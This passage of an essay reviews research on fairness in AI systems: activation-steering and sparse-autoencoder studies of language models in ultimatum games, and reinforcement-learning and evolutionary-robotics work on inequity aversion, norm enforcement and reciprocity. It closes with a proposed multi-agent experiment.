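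The ultimatum game gives the best clue to what the direction represents. Positive steering made the model offer more as proposer and demand more as responder. Generosity wouldn't explain the higher demands, since a generous person has no obvious reason to reject a small offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, a dictator gives more when β is high, and a responder demands more when α is high. Steering acted as if it raised both, so it seems to push the model towards equal shares more than towards kindness.

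The direction could still be a push towards larger amounts when the subject is dividing money. In all these games the model had to state how much to give, contribute, send or demand, so a fairer or more generous answer was normally a larger number. A researcher could test this by asking the model, as dictator, how much it will keep instead of how much it will give. If the direction concerns sharing, positive steering should make that number smaller.

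Another test would use unequal contributions. Suppose Tom has to divide $100 with Dana, who did three quarters of the work. A direction that represents equity should move his offer towards $75, while one that represents equality should move it towards $50. Either result would be evidence of how the model judges shares, but in many such cases people would call only the $75 offer fair.

### Adding an emotion from outside

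Researchers can also steer a model towards an emotion. *Sparks of Rationality* compares two ways of doing this. One is to tell the model in the prompt to pretend to feel the emotion. The other is to add a direction to the model's internal activity, calculated from how it represents emotional and neutral texts. The paper found that models steered towards sadness or disgust mostly reject more low offers.

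Prompting a model to feel an emotion and adding that emotion to its activity changed its written reasoning in different ways. In one example, a model had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it noted that the user wanted it to pretend and considered what a frightened person would do. When the researchers added fear to its activity, it wrote "I'm shaking" in the middle of its reasoning and then corrected itself. The paper calls the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking". Prompts often had extreme effects on choices, while added activity had smaller, less reliable effects that were more like those seen in people.

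Adding activity puts no emotional words in the prompt, so it shows that a model's representations of emotion can affect its response to an unfair offer even if nobody asks how it feels. The evidence is still indirect, because a model that reasons in writing may then produce emotional words and respond to those.

The offer also didn't cause the sadness and disgust in these experiments. A person who has just watched a sad film may reject more offers, but that doesn't show that unfairness normally makes people sad. These experiments show only that adding emotional activity can change a choice. To show that outrage leads a model to punish, researchers would need to find that an unfair split raises some emotional activity by itself, and that suppressing this activity reduces punishment.

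An emotional direction may not match the human emotion it is named after either. Angry people tend to recommend less help for welfare recipients, but adding the anger direction to the main model in *Sparks of Rationality* made the model recommend more help. The researchers suggest that the direction may mix anger at a particular person with moral outrage, which could make someone more willing to help the poor.

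### The trouble with naming a direction

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, as a responder in the ultimatum game. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that were most active when the model considered an offer. The top three concerned payoffs in social settings, cooperation and competition in game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. Another prominent feature concerned descriptions of experiments and their participants' tasks.

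Another language model wrote these descriptions from examples, so they may be inaccurate. But if the last one is right, the model represented the offer partly as something from a research study, which makes it more plausible that models draw on what they have read about the game.

Fan and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activity whether it will accept an offer. They then pushed the activity in the direction the probe associated with accepting or rejecting. This let them move the smallest offer the model usually accepted to targets between 30 and 60 tokens out of 100, although the effect weakened at the extremes.

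Steering may change how large the offer appears to the model rather than how it judges fairness. The model accepted large offers and rejected small ones, so a probe could predict its choices just by detecting how much the proposer had offered. Pushing the activity in the accepting direction might then make the model treat an offer of 30 tokens as if it were 50, without changing what it treats as a fair share. Researchers could test this by asking the model to repeat the offer while they steer it.

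Fan and colleagues call the direction that moves the responder toward accepting offers "altruism". The name is odd because a responder who cares only about money also accepts every positive offer. It also conflicts with the result from Zhang and colleagues, whose similarly named "generous" direction had the opposite effect, making the responder demand more. Researchers have to establish what a direction represents by testing its effects in many situations, because the label of the examples they used to find it isn't reliable evidence.

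Worked examples in the prompt can sometimes change a model's behaviour more than steering does. When Fan and colleagues gave a model examples with written reasoning and varied how many ended in acceptance, the smallest offer the model would accept ranged from about 10 to 40 tokens. In studies of fairness judgements, steering is more useful for finding a cause than for controlling the result.

### From a cause to a feeling

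Changing a feature can show that it affects a model's offer, but not whether it does the same job as anything in people. If a person compares two shares and objects to the gap, some state in her brain must vary with the gap and affect what she does. A similar process in a model would need features that become more active as the gap grows, respond less when the person with more has done more work, and make an objection more likely. Researchers could test for each of these properties separately. The features found so far affect how much a model gives and demands, but nobody has shown that they respond to all the facts that people consider relevant.

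It is harder to tell whether a causal feature shows that the model feels anything. A novelist's note that a character is furious will affect what the character does in the next chapter, even though the notebook feels nothing. In the same way, a feature that makes the word "hate" more likely could represent the anger of whoever the text is about, including the character the model is playing.

A functionalist would reply that the notes do nothing unless the novelist reads them. Suppose an unfair act raised some activity in a model, and that activity directed its attention to the offender, led it to pay to punish him, and faded when he apologised. Functionalists would then have good reason to call the activity a form of anger. Véliz would still want evidence that the model could feel pleasure or pain, which neither patching nor steering provides.

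These methods could at least show whether a model's emotional activity behaves like resentment, which Strawson described as a response to ill will or indifference and not just to harm. A researcher could show the model the same 80–20 split twice, once as the proposer's choice and once as the result of a random draw. If the activity rose equally in both cases, it would be a response to the inequality and not to the proposer's attitude.

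## Whether fairness emerges in artificial agents that must cooperate

Language models learn from human writing, so their behaviour can't show whether they would have become fair through cooperation alone. Agents that start with random networks and aren't trained on human writing are better evidence. Researchers have tried rewarding such agents for fairness, training them among others that react to what they do, and breeding them over many generations. Each approach should be judged by how much of the fairness emerged without the designers supplying it.

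### Putting fairness in the reward

The usual way to reward fairness comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), which adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to agents that move around a simulated world. Mao and colleagues later used a similar reward in their orchard.

The original formula compares payoffs that arrive together. In an orchard, one agent may eat an apple now and another may eat one ten steps later. If the program compared their rewards at each step, it would find inequality twice, although both ate the same amount. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total, e, that fades with time:

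e now = γλ × e at the previous step + reward now

Here γ and λ are settings that together determine how fast the total fades. If γλ is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 the step after that. At each step, the agent learns from

own reward now − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

Here the shortfall and the lead are gaps between running totals. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. The β penalty is small at each step, but it recurs for as long as the gap lasts. With γλ at 0.9, an agent that eats one apple while the others eat nothing loses 0.05 of reward, then 0.045, and so on, for a total of half an apple.

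Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if an agent leaves it to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up one point to fine another agent 50.

| Game | Agents that disliked having more | Agents that disliked having less |
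|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Much more cooperation, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | A small improvement when all five had this dislike | A large improvement in sustainability, even with only one such agent |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning the river, which makes apples grow for the others. An agent that is behind can fine those ahead of it, but a fine doesn't show anyone that the river needs cleaning.

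Fines work better in Harvest, where cooperating means holding back. Suppose one agent is eight apples ahead of four others who are level. With α at 5, each of the four at first loses 5 × 8/4 = 10 points a step because of that lead. An agent that fines the leader loses one point and falls one behind the other three, for which it loses 5 × 3/4 = 3.75 points a step, but it no longer loses the 10 because the leader is no longer ahead of it. Punishing greed therefore benefits the agent immediately, even if it has learned nothing about how apples grow back. When the researchers delayed the deductions for inequality, the benefit disappeared. The deductions seem to warn agents early of damage that would otherwise show up too late for them to connect it with their own behaviour.

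Both dislikes had drawbacks. Groups that relied on fines lost much of their income to them, and agents that disliked being ahead were easy to exploit unless the whole group shared that dislike.

The agents learned to clean and police, but the designers supplied the idea that equal rewards are best and let every agent see how the others were doing. Like the original, the formula ignores who did the work. If two agents cleaned all day, three only ate, and all five got the same number of apples, none of them would have a reason to object under this formula.

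Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, added concern for the other agent's welfare to the dislike of inequality. For two agents, their reward is

u = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where s is the weight on the agent's own payoff. If ρ is 1, this is a weighted sum and the gap doesn't matter. As ρ falls, a low payoff for either agent drags the result down more. The payoffs are the rewards that each agent goes on to earn, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared past rewards.

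Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times in a version of Cleanup where half of the attempts to clean failed. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in 1,000 steps.

| What each agent's reward contained | Both cleaned | One cleaned | Neither cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, other's payoff and equality | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion, as in Hughes and colleagues | 2 | 7 | 1 |
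| The average of both payoffs | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Own payoff only | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The pairs with the combined reward also earned about twice as much as the inequity-averse pairs. When the researchers varied the settings separately, agents that gave more weight to their partner cleaned more, and a stronger preference for equality made the two agents split the cleaning more evenly.

These agents are not much like people, though. In this game s was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2. With those settings, an agent dividing ten dollars would maximize u by giving away $7.43, while people in the dictator game give away 28% on average. The trained agents also tended not to fine free riders, which Wei and colleagues see as a limitation because punishment helps sustain human cooperation.

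### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents themselves settle which acts are wrong. They can zap one another with a beam that freezes the target for a while. If a second zap follows soon enough, the target also loses ten points. A public record, which the researchers compare to gossip, shows each time an agent could have zapped another and whether it did.

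Each agent has an extra network, the classifier, that uses this record to learn what the group punishes. It estimates the probability of a zap from the scene just before each opportunity. If it estimates 0.8 and a zap follows, its error is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If no zap follows, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training reduces the average error. The agent earns a small bonus for zapping when its classifier's estimate is at least 0.5, and in most of the experiments it loses twice as much for zapping when the estimate is lower.

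The researchers tried this in an orchard with red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the orchard it covers, so everyone gains if the group settles on one. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and they would all rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, which makes free riders easy to spot.

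Groups with the classifier settled on one colour more often and earned more. They zapped about as much as other groups, but more consistently punished free riding and planting the wrong colour. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because of accidents early in training. This fits the view of Sugden and Skyrms that a norm can persist just because everyone enforces it.

The agents' first norms may have been crude. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that one was to zap any agent that might compete for a berry in view. They also had to freeze the classifier partway through training. When it kept learning, the groups' earnings rose early and then fell back. This may be because an offence that had become rare dropped out of the record and the classifier stopped recognizing it, whereas people still know that theft is wrong even if nobody in their village steals.

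Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that had to learn to obey and enforce a rule supplied by the environment. One of 24 kinds of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, and agents with no rule against eating the berry never learned to avoid it. In other groups, eating the berry changed how an agent looked to the others. Another agent could then punish it, losing 20 points but gaining 35. Agents in these groups learned first to punish and then to avoid the berry.

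Adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry helped artificial agents avoid a poisonous one, probably because it gave them more practice at punishing violations. In this version of the study, the extra taboo raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training, but the published paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), reports that overall returns improved.

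The environment in this experiment marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the enforcers were closer to bounty hunters than to people who punish a cheat at a loss to themselves. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show norms emerging. Both studies do show that agents can learn to enforce a rule without understanding its purpose, but neither tested rules about fair shares.

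### Judging a share or predicting a refusal

In *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish, 2022), agents learned about dividing a sum by playing the proposer in the ultimatum game against a computer model of a human responder. The model compares each offer with an expected offer, and gives losses more weight when its simulated mood is bad and less when it is good.

The proposer could offer any multiple of 10% of the sum. It kept a tally of how often the responder had accepted each offer. Before each game, it used the tallies to draw a plausible acceptance rate for every offer, multiplied each rate by the value of the share it would keep, and made the offer with the highest result. The rates for offers it had seldom tried were uncertain, so it sometimes drew a high rate for one of them and tried that offer again.

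Proposers settled on offering 50% to a responder in a neutral mood, 60% to one in a bad mood and 40% to one in a good mood. A person who only wanted money would do the same if she knew how the responder would react. Most people wouldn't say that someone deserves a smaller share because she is in a good mood. The proposers were predicting rejection and had no way to distinguish an unfair offer from an unprofitable one, so they would learn to keep everything if the responder couldn't refuse.

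Hughes and colleagues' agents did better when nobody could refuse. In one test, two agents were in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its apples to the other. Selfish agents never pressed it, but agents whose reward was reduced for having more than the other did, even though they could only lose apples by pressing it. Their concern for the other agent didn't depend on what it might do in return, but the designers had written that concern into the reward.

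Vinitsky and colleagues' agents are harder to classify. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how far someone holds a norm for its own sake by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. By that measure, these agents hold their norms only as enforcers. They earn a bonus for zapping the right targets, which gives them some motive to enforce the group's norms for their own sake, but they have no such motive to obey them. An agent that nobody could zap would have good reason to stop planting and live off the others' work, while still zapping anyone else who did so.

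The classifier's judgments are also predictions of what the group will punish, so it would treat a crowd turning on someone as evidence that the victim had done wrong. A person watching the same scene can think that the crowd is being unfair.

### Breeding agents that return favours

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed the networks that control robots, usually in simulation. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) tested whether robots rewarded only for foraging would evolve to help robots that had helped them.

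Robots foraged in pairs, and now and then one got stuck. Its partner could free it five times faster than it could free itself, but had to come close and stay there, which took time away from eating. A stuck robot changed colour, so its partner could easily see it needed help. Each robot's behaviour depended on 182 inherited connection strengths, and robots that gathered more food had more offspring. One input recorded how often the robot's current partner had helped it.

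Helping evolved when the researchers paired each robot with a clone of itself. With unrelated partners, helping stayed very rare in all ten runs of 2,000 generations, and the robots' behavior did not depend on how their partners had treated them.

André and Nolfi then checked whether reciprocity was possible and worthwhile in this world. They bred an efficient reciprocator by rewarding robots directly for helping partners who had helped them. When they added about one of these robots per generation to ordinary populations, reciprocity survived in all 15 runs, which showed that it was useful once it existed, even though it never arose by itself.

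Reciprocity was hard to evolve because it required many changes. The reciprocating robots bred for the study differed from a selfish one in 25 connections on average, and the closest differed in 15. Robots with only some of the changes did badly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they didn't eat, and others bumped into their partners and couldn't get away. Natural selection usually improves a clumsy new ability step by step, but returning favours helps only if enough others already do it.

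By a rough calculation, all the changes were very unlikely to happen at once. The program stored each connection as eight binary digits and altered each digit with a probability of 1%, so a given connection had about a 7.7% chance of changing in a newborn robot. Even if any change to a connection were enough, the chance that 15 particular connections all changed together would be about 2 in 10¹⁷, and each run produced only 200,000 robots. Other combinations of changes might also have worked, which would raise the odds.

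Simple game models avoid this problem because the modeller supplies "help those who helped you" as a ready-made rule that a selfish agent can acquire through a single mutation. When André and Nolfi made the same assumption about their robots, reciprocity did spread. Such a model can show that a fair strategy would last once it appeared, but not that evolution was likely to produce it.

The lesson applies less to Debove and colleagues' simulations, where fairness was mostly a matter of degree. An agent that demands 21% is hardly different from one that demands 20%, so demands could rise gradually when partners were easy to replace. But the program already let agents recognise an offer, know each partner's contribution and leave. Robots that also had to evolve those abilities might never come to demand a fair share.

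Reciprocity has plainly evolved in people, and André and Nolfi don't claim that it can't evolve. Their robots kept the same partner throughout each trial, so a badly treated robot couldn't look for a better partner. A language model can already recognise individuals and follow who did what, so it might need only small adjustments to start returning favours.

### Strict machines among simulated people

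*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to explore whether fair machines could make people fairer. Its "humans" are 100 simulated proposers and 100 simulated responders, who tend to copy whoever earns more in the same role. Proposers offer either half or a tenth of the sum. Some responders accept either offer, while others accept only half. The researchers added AI agents with fixed strategies.

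Generous AI proposers did little to promote fairness among responders. A responder who accepts everything gets all the generous offers that a strict responder gets, plus the low offers that the strict one rejects, so being strict never earns more. Strict AI responders promoted fairness much better because they made low offers less profitable. A proposer who offers half keeps 0.5 for certain, while one who offers a tenth keeps 0.9 only if the responder accepts. This agrees with the model of Nowak and his colleagues, in which refusals lead proposers to make fair offers.

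A third kind of AI agent knows in advance what each responder will accept. It offers half to strict responders and a tenth to the rest, which gives simulated people a reason to become strict. Song and colleagues report that when players almost always copied higher earners, it took about eight of these agents to make both groups fair, compared with 58 strict AI responders.

Both numbers look too low. With 58 strict AI responders and 100 people who accept anything, a low offer succeeds 63% of the time and earns 0.57 on average, which is still more than 0.5. Low offers earn less than 0.5 only with more than 80 strict AI responders. When every human proposer makes low offers, a responder does better by being strict only if there are more than 25 of the AI agents that adjust their offers. Players in the model sometimes change strategy by chance, but at this setting they would rarely keep one that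 earned less, so someone should repeat the calculation.

The AI agents that adjust their offers also promote fairness, but they give the smallest shares to the people least able to stand up for themselves. The population may end up dividing money equally even though the agents judge only what each person will accept.

### Combining the ingredients

The accounts of human fairness point to four ingredients that a machine's history might need. They are partner choice, reputation, sanctions and lasting needs, meaning that too small a share does harm that the agent can't easily undo. The studies discussed here include some of them:

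| Study | Partner choice | Reputation | Sanction | Lasting needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | No | Agents see one another's recent rewards | Fines | No |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Rewards depend on the partner's rewards | Fines, which agents tended not to use | No |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | No | Colours show recent behaviour | Zaps, with a public record | No |
| Köster and colleagues | No | Marks show who broke a taboo | Profitable punishment | Poison makes later food worth less |
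| Nobandegani and colleagues | No | The proposer remembers which offers succeeded | Refusal | No |
| André and Nolfi | No | Robots remember how their partner treated them | A robot can withhold help | Food determines offspring, but no robot starves |
| Song and colleagues | No | Some AI agents know what each responder will accept | Refusal | No |

None of these agents could leave a partner for a better one, although partner choice explains proportional shares better than the other factors. Debove and colleagues' agents could leave, but they couldn't punish partners and were never at risk of starving. None of the trained agents above had to work out how much of a shared product each partner had earned.

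An experiment could put all four ingredients into one simulated world. Each agent would have a store of energy that runs down, and would stop for good if it ran out. Most food would take two agents to gather, and some agents would work faster than others. The agent that ended up with the food would decide how much to give its partner. The partner could accept the share, accept a loss to penalize the divider, or leave and spend time looking for someone else. Only nearby agents could watch the work and the division. Each agent's reward would depend on its own energy, not on equality or any other agent's payoff.

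Researchers could first train the agents to forage, recognise individuals and remember what each had done, to avoid the problem that stopped André and Nolfi's robots. They would then run the main experiment in sixteen versions, one for each combination of the four ingredients being present or absent, and repeat each version with several populations. If shares became proportional to work only when agents could leave, that would strongly support the partner-choice account. If fines alone produced stable but arbitrary divisions, as they produced blue orchards, that would favour the view that fairness is a convention.

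The researchers would also need to separate judgement from self-interest. They could give agents a signal they can send without penalty, which others could learn to treat as a complaint. After training, an agent with no stake in the result would watch two strangers divide some food. If it complained about an equal split when one stranger had done three quarters of the work, but not when both had worked equally, it would be responding to contribution. The researchers would also vary something irrelevant, such as where the food was.

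As a final check, dividers would play with partners who could not leave, fine them or tell anyone. The agents would need enough practice to learn that keeping everything had no bad consequences. If they soon began to keep everything, their earlier fairness was a way of avoiding those consequences, like the offers of Nobandegani and colleagues' proposers. If they still gave more to hard-working partners, they would have acquired a preference for fair shares that nobody had written into their reward.
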